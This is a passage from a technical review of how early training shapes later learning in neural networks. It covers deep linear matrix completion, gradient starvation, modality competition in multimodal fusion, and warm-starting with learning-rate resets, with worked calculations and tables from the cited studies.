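| Layers | Size of the second mode |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 |
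| 3 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.20 |

A deep network can therefore fit the observed entries with a few large modes before the others have grown much. The calculation assumes the modes keep their directions while they grow, which is only approximately true. It also depends on small starting weights. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, a 2020 paper on the same preference, notes that large starting weights can put training in the *lazy* regime, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values.

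### From rank 10 to rank 5

A network that has already learned one task doesn't start the next with small weights. Kleinman and colleagues generated random 100-by-100 matrices and revealed 2,000 entries of each, in the same positions for both tasks. They trained a network on a rank-10 matrix for a varying number of epochs, then on a rank-5 matrix for another 30,000. They kept the learning rate constant and used all the observed entries at every step, so the gradients had no sampling noise.

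A one-layer network was equally bad at predicting hidden entries with or without training on the first task. Networks with two or three layers ended up with larger errors if they had trained on the first task for long enough, and the relative increase was greater with three layers.

In a second experiment, the early data were correct but incomplete. The network first trained on 1,000 entries of the final matrix and then on 1,500. A long first phase did harm here too, again more in deeper networks. For comparison, these are the average squared errors of networks that trained only on the final task:

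| Layers | Error in the rank experiment | Error with 1,500 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.795 | 0.864 |
| 2 | 0.053 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.118 |

Kleinman and colleagues report the harm relative to these baselines. If they mean a ratio, an increase of 0.0009 in the rank experiment would be tenfold with three layers but less than 2 percent with two. Part of the apparent effect of depth may therefore come from the deeper networks' lower baselines. This is less of a concern in the second experiment, where the baselines are closer together.

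In three-layer networks, training first on a rank-10 matrix harmed later learning of a rank-5 matrix, but training first on a matrix of rank 2 or 5 did not. A different first task therefore does harm only if it leaves the network with more modes than the second task needs.

The effect disappeared with more data. When both tasks had 3,000 or 4,000 observed entries, training on the rank-10 task did no lasting harm, no matter how long it continued. In the experiment with incomplete data, Kleinman and colleagues found harm when the final task had 1,250 or 1,500 entries, but not when it had many more.

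### Why the extra modes stay

When the task changes, the residual is large. A network starting from small weights would remove it by growing about five modes, but one that has already learned the rank-10 task can instead adjust its existing modes. Once these fit the observed entries, the residual is zero and training stops, although the hidden entries may still be wrong.

The parameter counts suggest why this happens with 2,000 entries. A rank-10 matrix has 1,900 free parameters, so 2,000 entries barely constrain it, and a rank-11 matrix has 2,079, which is usually enough to fit them whatever their values. To fit 3,000 arbitrary entries, the network would need about 17 modes. Ten leftover modes then can't easily produce a wrong matrix that fits, so some residual remains until the network has removed the extra ones. (Counting parameters is only a rule of thumb, because the positions of the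 entries also matter.)

The singular values during training support this account. With 2,000 observed entries, a three-layer network that switched tasks by epoch 10,000, before it had learned many modes, reached a low-rank solution and predicted the hidden entries well. When the switch came later, extra modes remained. With 4,000 observed entries, the network always finished with exactly five modes.

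In a simpler test, Kleinman and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a rank-6 matrix and then removed one mode of strength 20 from the target. When all the matrix entries are visible, the unwanted mode causes errors that training can correct. The mode's strength, a, then follows τ da/dt = −2a², which reduces it from 20 to about 0.5 in time τ. The simulation matched the theory with all entries visible and nearly matched it with half of them visible. With only 1,500 visible entries, the network never reached the lowest possible rank.

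Shin and Yun (2026) proved in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* that this can happen with a two-by-two matrix. A two-layer network first trains on only the two diagonal entries, both equal to 1. From a suitable start, it learns zeros elsewhere, which gives a matrix of rank 2. Training then adds the top-right entry, which is 0.5. A rank-1 matrix would need 2 in the bottom-left corner, but the network's prediction there becomes negative and stays negative. The network fits the new entry quickly by changing its existing solution, so it never finds the rank-1 solution.

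They also proved a more general result for two-layer networks. If a trained network already has a small enough loss on the enlarged data, the network enters the lazy regime, where the loss falls exponentially but the weights move too little to lower the rank much. Fitting the early data well can therefore prevent the larger weight change needed to recover the hidden entries.

### Does depth make the harm worse?

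Shin and Yun reached the opposite conclusion to Kleinman and colleagues about depth. They trained networks with two to five layers on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix, then added 1,000 more. The early training harmed the two-layer networks most and the deeper ones little, because the deeper networks had found nearly low-rank solutions even in the first phase.

This difference arises from how the observed entries interact during training. In a two-layer network, each entry depends on one row of one weight matrix and one column of the other. Two entries affect each other's learning only if they share a row or column, or if a chain of other observed entries connects them. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) analyses how this connectivity determines whether two-layer networks find low-rank solutions. With three or more layers,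 every entry depends on all the weights in the middle layers, so even unconnected entries affect each other's learning.

Shin and Yun's equations show how large the difference can be for a ten-by-ten matrix of ones with only the diagonal revealed. If the off-diagonal weights in each layer start at a tenth of the diagonal ones, a two-layer network ends with one singular value of 3.3 and nine of 0.74, however small the initial weights are. A three-layer network whose diagonal weights start at 0.1 ends with one singular value of 9.96 and nine of about 0.004, which is almost the right answer.

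Shin and Yun attribute the disagreement to two differences in method. Kleinman and colleagues measured relative error and trained for a fixed number of epochs, whereas Shin and Yun measured absolute error and trained until the loss fell below a threshold. A network still removing old modes counts as damaged in the first design but can recover in the second. Shin and Yun also used a different amount of data, with 3,000 entries in the final task. Kleinman and colleagues had likewise found little harm to three-layer networks when the final task had plenty of data. The two groups therefore agree that early training can do harm, but greater depth doesn't always make it worse.

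Penalizing large weights doesn't necessarily remove a network's excess modes. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, showed that gradient descent with weight decay can get stuck at solutions whose rank is too high when a linear network has more than two layers. If each step uses one randomly chosen entry, the noise can move the network to a lower rank, and with a small enough penalty and learning rate it never moves back up. But Wang and Jacot warn that this move can take an extremely long time. In one small example, all five four-layer networks moved to a lower rank within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

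### Duration is not the same as timing

Kleinman and colleagues describe these results as critical learning periods, but the results don't show that early training is especially sensitive. The experiment varied only how long the first task lasted, and a longer first task also ended later. Kleinman and colleagues did not move a rank-10 phase of fixed length to different points in training, as Achille and colleagues had done with blurred images.

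A late interruption might do just as much harm. Suppose a network learns the rank-5 matrix and then trains on the rank-10 matrix long enough to learn it. When the rank-5 task returned, the network would again have too many modes, and 2,000 entries might again be too few to remove them. In the blocked-pathway model, by contrast, a late block had almost no effect.

The experiment shows that the result depends on the network's training history. All the networks trained on the final task for the same time at the same learning rate, but they reached different answers because they started from different weights.

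The size of the original random weights also matters. With smaller weights, the first task's modes took longer to emerge, so the task could last longer before it harmed generalization. But once it had lasted long enough, the harm was greater. In this comparison the final task lasted 50,000 epochs, long enough for even the networks with the smallest original weights to converge without a first task.

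### When earlier weights are overwritten

Braun, Dominé and colleagues (2022), in *Exact learning dynamics of deep linear networks with prior knowledge*, solved the training equations for two-layer linear networks that start from the weights of an earlier task. Their derivation assumes whitened inputs, balanced layers and some technical conditions on the weights and the task. Under these conditions, the network always reaches the best solution for the new task, and its final function does not depend on the old task.

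This doesn't contradict the matrix completion results, because Braun and colleagues' data determine every entry of the matrix the network has to learn, leaving no hidden entries where old modes could remain. Forgetting is then complete, and its extent depends only on how much the two tasks' correlation matrices differ. In simulations with nonlinear networks, forgetting was usually greater and the formula no longer predicted it reliably.

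The solution also predicts that reusing old structure helps little. Braun and colleagues first trained a network on a tree of living things, then on a colour hierarchy with the same items and tree structure but new properties. The network learned the second task no faster than one with random weights of similar size.

Earlier knowledge can even slow learning down. Suppose that a network has learned a mode of strength s, with equal weights b and c in its two layers, and the target changes to −s. The product a = bc has to become negative, but the two weights receive equal gradients and remain equal, so their product can't fall below zero. It follows

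τ da/dt = −2a(s + a)

and stops at zero, which is a saddle point. In practice, tiny numerical differences between b and c eventually grow and let the network escape, but only after a long delay. Exchanging two neighbouring items in the tree, such as two fish, has the same effect because it reverses the mode that separates them. A one-layer network has no such delay. The unequal layers that Dominé and colleagues analysed can avoid it too. If b² starts out larger than c², it stays larger, so b never reaches zero and c can change sign.

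The amount of new data determines whether the old weights continue to matter. Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2024), in *Features are fate*, analysed deep linear networks with many inputs and one output, trained on one task and then on n examples of another. If n is larger than the number of inputs d, the earlier training has no effect on the final error. If it is smaller, earlier training changes the average error by

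(1 − n/d)(1 − 2 cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the correct weights for the two tasks, both scaled to length 1. The new examples cover only some directions in the space of inputs. In the others, a network trained from scratch keeps its weights near zero, while a pretrained one keeps the old task's weights, which are better than zero only if cos θ is above 0.5. With half as many examples as inputs and no noise, training from scratch gives an average error of 0.5. Starting from the old task lowers this to 0.2 if cos θ is 0.8, but raises it to 0.8 if cos θ is 0.2.

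## 2021 to 2026: what happens when the sources differ in strength

When two pathways receive identical inputs, only a head start can favour one of them. Real sources also differ in how strongly they correlate with the target. Researchers have often found that networks trained on several *modalities* (kinds of input, such as images, sound and text) make little use of some of them. Sometimes a network trained on one modality is more accurate than one trained on all of them.

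### A strong feature can starve a weak one

*Gradient starvation* is the loss of training signal for one feature because the network has already learned another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where a more frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) extended the idea to features that differ in strength, in networks trained with *cross-entropy*. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

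With two classes, let m be the network's output in favour of the correct one. The gradient from an example is then proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong class:

α = 1/(1 + e^m)

This α acts as the example's residual. An untrained network has m = 0 and α = 0.5. If a strong feature raises m to 5, α falls to 0.0067, and the gradient for every other feature in that example falls to about 1.3 percent of what it was.

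Cross-entropy therefore creates competition between features that would not compete under squared error. In a one-layer network with squared error, uncorrelated features don't affect each other's learning. With cross-entropy, all the features in an example share its α, so a network that is already confident about the example learns little more from any of them.

Pezeshki and colleagues proved that making the stronger of two features even stronger lowers a network's response to the weaker one. Their proof applies to a network in the lazy regime, trained with weight decay, when the two features overlap slightly in the examples. The effect is present at the end of training, so it is more than a delay in learning the weaker feature.

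They tested the idea on handwritten digits that were either red or green. The network had to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels were wrong, so shape alone could give at most 75 percent accuracy. The colour matched the label in 80 or 90 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images.

| Training | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on test images |
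|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with colour | 91.1% | 23.7% |
| Spectral decoupling, with colour | 70.0% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary, without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

A network that used only colour would score about 10 percent on the test images, so the ordinary network had learned a little about shape. When trained without colour, it learned shape almost as well as the wrong labels allow. The network therefore learned the weaker feature much better once the stronger one was removed, as we would expect if colour had been suppressing shape.

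As a remedy, Pezeshki and colleagues propose *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. The penalty discourages the network from becoming very confident because of one feature, so examples with that feature keep supplying gradient for learning others. The network still learns colour. On coloured images with no digit, it and an ordinary network both scored 9.4 percent, but it was less confident than the ordinary network, which was completely confident in its wrong answers. This lower confidence meant that shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present.

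The score of 68.4 percent is probably too high, because the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the test images, as is usual for this task. The method also helped on photographs of celebrities, where the network had to tell blond from dark hair and blond men made up only 0.85 percent of the training images. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 40 to 83 percent, while average accuracy fell from about 95 to 92 percent. The researchers had to tune four settings to get this result.

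Starvation can also be useful. If the strong feature is just as reliable on new data, a network that ignores the weaker ones may overfit less. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can predict every move from the arrows without learning chess.

### Random weights can decide which source wins

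A network doesn't always learn from the stronger source. In *Modality Competition*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022) analysed a network that processes two sources in separate layers and adds the results at the output. They proved that, for each class, the network usually learns from only one source, and that which one depends partly on the random starting weights.

The proof assumes that every class has its own feature in each source. Most examples contain this feature strongly in both sources, but in a small fraction μ of examples, it is too weak in one source to identify the class. The number of classes, K, is large, and the weights start small and random. The hidden units use a smoothed ReLU, whose output for small positive inputs is proportional to the input raised to a power of at least 3.

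Let Γ be how well the best-matching hidden unit is aligned with a class's feature in one source, and let S be the strength of that feature in the data. With an exponent of 3, early training approximately follows

dΓ/dt = SΓ²

so 1/Γ falls at a constant speed S, much as 1/w does in a three-layer pathway. The source with the larger starting value of SΓ wins the class. S comes from the data and Γ is a head start, so this product combines the two kinds of strength.

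Suppose the signal S is 2 for sound and 1 for pictures, but the alignment Γ happens to start at 0.01 for sound and 0.025 for pictures. After 39 units of time, Γ has reached 1 for pictures and only 0.045 for sound. The network learns the pictures first, although the sound has twice the signal. The loss then falls, which removes most of the remaining gradient, so the alignment for sound stays near its starting level until training has almost converged.

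The sources compete separately for each class, and even one with a much weaker signal has some chance of winning. The network can still fit all its training examples, but it fails on new examples where the winning source's feature is weak. If μ, the share of examples with a weak feature, is 1 percent for sound and 3 percent for pictures, and sound wins 70 percent of the classes, the error is about 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 percent. A network trained on sound alone would have a 1 percent error. A network that made full use of both sources would fail only when both features were weak, which is 0.03 percent of the time if the weaknesses are independent.

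Huang and colleagues also proved that the part of the network that processes a losing source can have a test error of at least 1/K when used alone, where K is the number of classes. They describe this as almost random guessing, but if the classes are equally common, random guessing gives an error of 1 − 1/K. A network that failed on only one class would have an error of 1/K. With 100 classes, the proven minimum is 1 percent, while random guessing gives an error of 99 percent.

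In an experiment on classifying items from a photograph and a text, the best single-source network beat the joint one. Huang and colleagues then tested the image part of the joint network separately. Its accuracy was zero on some classes, such as "fabric" and "business", that a network trained only on images could recognise to some extent. This fits the prediction that the joint network learns different classes from different sources, though it doesn't show that the starting weights determined which source it learned each class from.

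How much the starting weights matter depends on the exponent. If the exponent were 2, as it is for two-layer linear networks, Γ would grow exponentially at rate S, and a small difference in the starting values would matter much less than a difference in S.

### Early and late fusion

In *Understanding Unimodal Bias in Multimodal Deep Linear Networks*, Zhang, Latham and Saxe (2024) calculated how long a network relies on one source before it learns the other. They allowed the sources to be correlated and to have different variances, since real sources are rarely whitened.

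In a two-layer network with *early fusion*, both sources feed the same hidden layer. With *late fusion*, each source has its own hidden layer, and the network adds the two outputs. In early fusion, the shared output weights help the network learn the weaker source, as in the earlier deep linear networks, so it learns from both sources almost simultaneously. In late fusion, the sources don't share output weights, and the network learns the stronger source first. It then stays for a while near a saddle point, where it makes the best possible use of that source alone, before learning the weaker one. The loss hardly changes during this single-modality phase.

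For inputs that are single numbers, Zhang and colleagues obtain the following ratio between the learning times of the two sources in a late-fusion network:

t_B/t_A = 1 + (c_A − c_B) / |c_B − c_A c_AB/v_A|

Here c_A and c_B are the average products of each source with the target y, and A is the source with the larger value. The average product of the two sources with each other is c_AB, and v_A is the variance of A. (For inputs with many numbers, c_A and c_B become lists of such products, and the formula uses the lengths of these lists as vectors.)

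The terms follow from the early stages of training. At first the residual is the whole target, and the weights for each source grow exponentially at a rate of c/τ. If they start at a small size u₀, the network learns A at about

t_A = (τ/c_A) ln(1/u₀)

By then, B has completed a fraction c_B/c_A of its growth on a logarithmic scale. The numerator, c_A − c_B, represents the remaining growth.

The denominator is B's speed during that part. If A and B are correlated, a network that has learned A already predicts some of what B contributes. The term c_A c_AB/v_A is the part of B's correlation with the target that A has already accounted for, and only the rest can still drive learning from B.

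Suppose y = x_A + x_B, with variances of 4 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Then c_AB = 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1, c_A = 4 + 1 = 5 and c_B = 1 + 1 = 2. If we trained a separate network on each source, B would take 5/2 = 2.5 times as long as A. In joint training, the ratio is

1 + (5 − 2)/(2 − 5 × 1/4) = 1 + 3/0.75 = 5

If the sources are uncorrelated, c_A = 4 and c_B = 1, and the ratio is 4 in both cases. The additional delay in joint training therefore comes from the information that the sources share. We can see this more clearly from the learning times themselves, in units of τ ln(1/u₀):

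| Correlation between A and B | A | B alone | B together with A | Ratio in joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | never | 1.67 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 2.89 | 16.8 |

A positive correlation makes B faster to learn alone, because B then also predicts part of A's contribution. In joint training, the network learns that part from A first. With a correlation of 0.9, B takes eight times as long to learn as it would alone.

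With a correlation of −0.5, learning A instead helps the network learn B. The two contributions cancel so that B alone is uncorrelated with the target, and a linear network trained only on B would learn nothing. Once the network has learned A, the residual correlates with B. Learning one source can therefore hide or reveal the value of another, depending on how the two are correlated.

If the two sources are identical except for scale, the denominator is zero and the network never learns B, but a one-layer network still makes some use of a weaker copy.

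The formula closely matched simulations of linear networks and of two-layer ReLU networks on the same linear tasks. Replacing squared error with a logistic loss (cross-entropy for two classes) did not change the ratio, because early training is the same under both losses apart from a constant factor.

### Faster to learn does not mean more useful

The correlation c determines how quickly the network learns a source, but a source's usefulness also depends on its variance. By itself, source A can reduce the average squared error by c_A²/v_A. Zhang and colleagues give the example y = x_A + 4x_B, with uncorrelated sources that have variances of 9 and 1:

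| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target, c | 9 | 4 |
| Possible reduction in squared error | 9 | 16 |

The network learns A first because 9 is more than 4. This reduces the error from 25 to 16, whereas learning B first would have reduced it to 9.

The order of learning depends on the scale of the inputs. If we divide x_A by 3 so that it also has variance 1, its correlation with the target drops from 9 to 3, and the network learns B first, even though the information in the sources hasn't changed. In a linear network, whitening each source separately would make the network start with the source that explains more of the target, since c² then equals the possible reduction in error. Images and sound are harder to put on a common scale, because the order in a nonlinear network depends on the scale of the features it learns as well as that of the raw inputs.

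### When the bias becomes permanent

A late-fusion linear network eventually learns both sources unless one is redundant, so with enough data the single-modality phase is temporary. Zhang and colleagues showed that the phase can become permanent when data are scarce.

In one experiment, networks were trained on two sources of 50 numbers each, with some noise in the target. With 700 training examples, both the early-fusion and late-fusion networks were more accurate on new data than any network trained on a single source. With 70 examples, the networks had more weights than examples and could fit the noise. The early-fusion network learned both sources at about the same time, so stopping training shortly afterwards gave a good result.

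With late fusion, the network began to fit noise with the first source before it had learned the second, and its error on new data rose. *Early stopping*, the common practice of ending training when this error is lowest, would leave the second source unlearned. Training until the network had learned both could give a larger error than using only one source. The lasting bias in this case comes from stopping training, and more training would remove it but cause overfitting.

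### Joining the sources earlier

Deeper networks can also join the sources at an intermediate layer. When the network learns A, it enlarges all the weights after the joining point. These larger weights also multiply B's gradient, which shortens the delay in learning B. For a four-layer network with uncorrelated sources of variance 4 and 1 and initial weights of size 0.1 in each layer, the equations of Zhang and colleagues give a time ratio of 4 if the sources meet in the last layer, about 1.7 in the third and about 1.2 in the second.

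With late fusion, the ratio doesn't depend on the number of layers, because extra layers slow learning from both sources by the same factor. This assumes the weights for both sources start at the same size. In a four-layer late-fusion network, learning time is proportional to 1/(c u₀²), where c is a source's correlation with the target and u₀ is the starting size of its weights, so doubling u₀ helps a source as much as quadrupling c. In a two-layer network, learning time depends on u₀ only logarithmically, so doubling it has little effect.

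Zhang and colleagues found the same effect of fusion depth in nonlinear networks that received two pictures of handwritten digits at a time. Noise corrupted the first picture in 20 percent of examples and the second in 60 percent. They measured when the network reached 50 percent accuracy with each picture alone, and divided the later time by the earlier one:

| Layer where the pictures meet | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
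|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 3.38 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

Late fusion is sometimes better. In another task, where the target was a number x_A plus the exclusive-or of two other inputs, two-layer ReLU networks with late fusion always learned the target. With early fusion, the hidden units tended to align with x_A, and if x_A had a large variance, the network could get stuck using only x_A. This is a local minimum, so longer training doesn't help, unlike with the delay in a linear network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the best place to join the sources is a compromise, since separate layers make it easier to learn features specific to each source and shared layers reduce the bias towards one of them.

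### Giving the weaker source a head start

If head starts matter this much, training the weaker source alone before joint training should make the competition more even. Tang, Xu and colleagues developed this idea from the theory of Huang and colleagues in *Shaping Initial State Prevents Modality Competition in Multi-modal Fusion* (2025). They define a source's *effective competitive strength* for a class as the alignment of its weights with the class's feature, multiplied by a measure of the feature's strength in the data. With an exponent of 3, this is the product SΓ. Separate training increases the alignment but does not change the feature's strength in the data.

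Their theory predicts four outcomes, depending on which source is trained first and for how long. Training the stronger source first makes the imbalance worse. Training the weaker one first leaves the imbalance in place if it is too brief and reverses it if it is too long. If the length is suitable, the two strengths become close enough for the network to learn both. In their simplified model, the test error is then at most of order 1/K², compared with at least order 1/K when one source dominates.

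They tested this on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors express one of six emotions with face and voice. In ordinary joint training, the voice dominated. The visual part of the network stayed below 48 percent accuracy, although it could reach 53.4 percent when trained alone. Tang and colleagues then trained the two parts separately for different numbers of epochs before joining them. The final accuracies, in percent, were:

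| Epochs on voice alone | 1 epoch on pictures | 50 epochs | 100 epochs | 150 epochs | 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5 | 76.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 81.7 |
| 5 | 60.1 | 77.3 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 60.9 | 77.8 | 80.4 | 80.8 | 81.0 |
| 20 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 77.3 | 78.2 | 77.6 |
| 25 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 76.9 | 77.6 | 76.9 |

The large gain from training longer on pictures is weak evidence for the theory, because these networks had more training and a better visual part should help with or without competition. The effect of training longer on voice is more informative. After 150 epochs on pictures, increasing the separate training on voice from 5 to 25 epochs lowered the final accuracy from 83.1 to 77.6 percent. The theory predicts this harm from extra training on the source that is already dominant. There is little sign of the predicted reversal, since accuracy was less than one percentage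 point lower after 200 epochs on pictures than after 150.

Nobody can calculate competitive strength for a deep network whose true features are unknown, so Tang and colleagues tested it indirectly, by estimating how much information only one source provides and how much exists only in the combination of both. They proved that, in their model, a source with high competitive strength must carry a certain amount of information about the label, but an informative source isn't necessarily a strong competitor. Across the 25 starting points in the table, a larger imbalance between the sources was correlated with lower final accuracy (rank correlation −0.81), and more information found only in the combination was correlated with higher accuracy (0.68).

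Their automatic method uses these estimates to pause the dominant source and decide when joint training should begin. It reached 83.5 percent on CREMA-D, compared with 59.5 percent for ordinary joint training and 79.8 percent for the best other method they tested. Part of the gain over ordinary training may come from the joint stage, where they added a separate loss for each source. In another test, the method worked as well without the pausing rule as with its best setting. The timing of joint training therefore seems to have mattered more than keeping the sources balanced.

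### Attention can reinforce the imbalance

Many multimodal networks are transformers, which combine their inputs through *attention*. In the simplest version, the network learns a vector called the *query* and computes another vector, a *key*, for each piece of the input. The better a key matches the query, the more weight the network gives that piece. In principle, the network could rely on the pictures when the sound is poor, and vice versa.

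In *RollingQ*, Ni, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that this flexibility can disappear during training. They trained a network to recognise 31 kinds of action from video with sound. It gave most of its attention to the sound, even when they replaced the sound with random noise. Its accuracy was 67.0 percent, slightly below the 68.0 percent of a network that combined the two sources in a fixed way.

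They attribute this to a feedback loop. Both sources receive similar attention at first, but if one soon provides better features, the network learns to attend to it more. The attention weight also multiplies part of the gradient that reaches the source's layers, so a source with 80 percent of the attention gets about four times as much of this gradient as one with 20 percent, other things being equal. Its features then improve faster and receive still more attention. In a deep linear pathway, the weights in the other layers have a similar effect.

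The network favoured sound, although pictures were more informative. Networks trained on a single source reached 53.9 percent with sound and 57.0 percent with pictures. This resembles the linear example, in which the network first learns the source with the larger correlation even though the other source explains more, but Ni and colleagues did not measure how quickly networks learn each source.

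To break the loop, they checked the balance of attention at the end of each epoch and, if it was too uneven, rotated the query towards the keys of the neglected source before continuing training. Accuracy rose from 67.0 to 69.3 percent on the action videos and from 48.8 to 51.9 percent on CREMA-D, but by only half a point on a third dataset, which combines video and text. The network also became better at ignoring bad input. Across the action videos, the correlation between attention and whether the sound was noise rose from 0.44 to 0.78.

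After each rotation, attention drifted back towards the sound. Rotating the query removes one part of the sound's head start. The network still has the better features it has already learned from the sound, and any advantage the sound has in the data remains. This may be why the gains were modest. The analysis also covers only a single attention layer, while most transformers have many.

### A rival account: features that share neurons

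In all these explanations, the network neglects a source because another source is ahead of it. *A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (Chaudhuri, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause for what it calls *modality collapse*, where a trained network relies on only some of its sources.

Their explanation is that a neuron in the layers that combine the sources can respond to several unrelated features at once. Suppose one responds both to a useful feature of the sound and to noise in the pictures. Increasing its weight lets in more noise, and decreasing it loses part of the sound. The network may then settle on a compromise in which the useful features of the pictures contribute little, because it can't use them without the noise. The pictures could still reduce the error, but no available change to the weights would achieve this.

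Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute this sharing of neurons to the bias of gradient descent towards low rank, which gives the network fewer independent directions than it has features. They also argue that collisions between features of different sources become more common as the number of sources increases, and derive a lower bound on how common they are. They describe the bound's growth as quadratic, but if the sources' representations are all the same size, the bound for m sources is 1 − 1/m, which rises only from one half with two sources to three quarters with four.

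The two accounts make different assumptions about strength. The main theorem linking shared neurons to low rank assumes that every feature is equally informative about the label, so collapse could occur between equally informative sources. The theory of Zhang and colleagues predicts no delay when two sources have equal correlations and equal starting weights.

Chaudhuri and colleagues propose two remedies and test them on hospital records and on a task that combines images and sound. In the first, *distillation*, they train the layers for the neglected source to imitate the dominant source's representation before the network combines the two. In the second, they train an additional network to identify which source a representation came from, and train the layers for each source to make this impossible. They argue that both methods free up directions in which the network can separate noise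 from useful features.

Distillation doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, though, because it also includes training on the neglected source before the joint stage, as Tang and colleagues did. It should therefore help if the problem is a head start.

Changing where the network combines the sources is a better test, because the two accounts disagree about shared layers. If shared neurons cause the neglect, more shared layers should give noise from one source more chances to interfere with the other. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, shared layers help the weaker source catch up. Their experiment with noisy digits favours their theory, since the network learned the noisier picture with less delay when it combined the two pictures early. The late-fusion linear networks also learn one source first, even though none of their neurons receive both. But these results concern the order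 and speed of learning, so shared neurons could still explain why a network with many sources continues to ignore one of them after long training.

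## 2020 to 2026: larger learning rates can undo early dominance

Most of the experiments that found lasting effects of early training updated the weights in small steps. In the solvable models, the steps are often infinitely small. In the original blur experiments, the learning rate was either low throughout or had fallen far below its starting value by the time training switched to sharp images. The effects may therefore last because of what the network learned early, or because its weights no longer move far enough to learn anything else. Researchers can test which explanation is right by raising the learning rate after the early phase.

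### Warm-starting

*Warm-starting* means beginning a new round of training from the weights of an earlier round instead of random ones. For example, a company that receives new pictures every day might continue training yesterday's network on the enlarged collection. This saves time, but Ash and Adams (2019) found in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* that it produces less accurate networks than training from scratch.

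They trained networks on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images and then on all of them. For comparison, they trained new networks on all the images from the start. The accuracies on held-out images, in percent, were:

| Network | Optimizer | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Stochastic gradient descent | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| ResNet-18 | Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three layers | Stochastic gradient descent | 39.0 | 37.4 |
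| Three layers | Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| One layer | Stochastic gradient descent | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| One layer | Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

All these accuracies are low, partly because the learning rate was only 0.001 and there was no data augmentation. The one-layer network lost less than a point of accuracy, as expected, because its loss has no separate minima where training could end up.

The early images were as sharp and as well labeled as the later ones, but there were fewer of them. Even a few early epochs on half the data reduced a ResNet-18's final accuracy.

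Ash and Adams noticed that the new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones, which the network already fitted. To correct this imbalance, they proposed *shrink and perturb*, which multiplies every weight by a number λ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise before each new round of training. In a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms, shrinking multiplies the outputs by λ^L, so the ranking of the classes stays the same but the predictions become less confident.

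This restores the residual for the old images. Suppose a three-layer network with two classes favours the correct class by m = 5, so it gives the wrong class a probability of 0.0067. With λ = 0.6, m falls to 5 × 0.6³ = 1.08 and this probability rises to 0.25, which makes the example's gradient at the output almost 40 times as large. When Ash and Adams added 1,000 images at a time, a ResNet with λ = 0.6 was as accurate as one retrained from scratch each time and trained much faster.

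They also tried every combination of three learning rates and four batch sizes in the two rounds. Some warm-started networks then matched the accuracy of new ones, but they took about as long to train. The final weights of these networks correlated little with the weights from the first round. Large steps therefore seem to have restored accuracy by erasing most of what the network had learned.

No single remedy worked best in every network tested in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025). Penalties on large weights helped most small networks but not the larger VGG-16. Resetting the last layer worked well in VGG-16, as did shrink and perturb, but both helped the small networks only slightly.

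### Resetting the learning rate after a deficit

Pawlak treated warm-starting as another kind of deficit and tested it alongside blur, using the same ResNet-18, images and schedule. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent per epoch. For the warm-starting deficit, the network trained on only 1,000 images, 2 percent of the total. After either deficit, each network trained for 160 epochs on the full set of sharp images.

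Both deficits lowered the final accuracy, and warm-starting on the small set of sharp images lowered it more than any image corruption in the study. Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when the deficit ended removed all of the damage from warm-starting and most of the damage from blur.

Restarting at a higher learning rate gave better final accuracy, while restarting at 0.001 made the damage worse if the deficit ended at epoch 20 or 40. On the normal schedule, the rate would still have been about 0.054 or 0.030 at those points, so restarting at 0.001 cut it sharply. A restart therefore helps only if it raises the learning rate.

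Without a reset, the type of corruption also affected how much damage remained. At a moderate severity, Pawlak sorted the corruptions into three groups:

| Lasting loss of accuracy | Corruptions during the deficit |
|---|---|
| None measurable | Brightness, saturation, spatter |
| Less than 2 percentage points | Gaussian, defocus, motion and zoom blur; fog, frost, snow; impulse noise |
| More than 2 percentage points | Pixelation, elastic distortion, glass blur, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, speckle noise |

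After a long deficit of moderate severity, Gaussian noise did more damage than Gaussian blur or pixelation. At the highest severity, pixelation did the most damage and noise the least, which fits the earlier finding that pure noise does less harm than blur.

In a last experiment, Pawlak corrupted only the images of certain classes. Afterwards, the networks often confused these classes with the others. When five of the ten classes had been corrupted, the networks mistook corrupted classes for clean ones and vice versa, but did not become worse at telling the clean classes apart.

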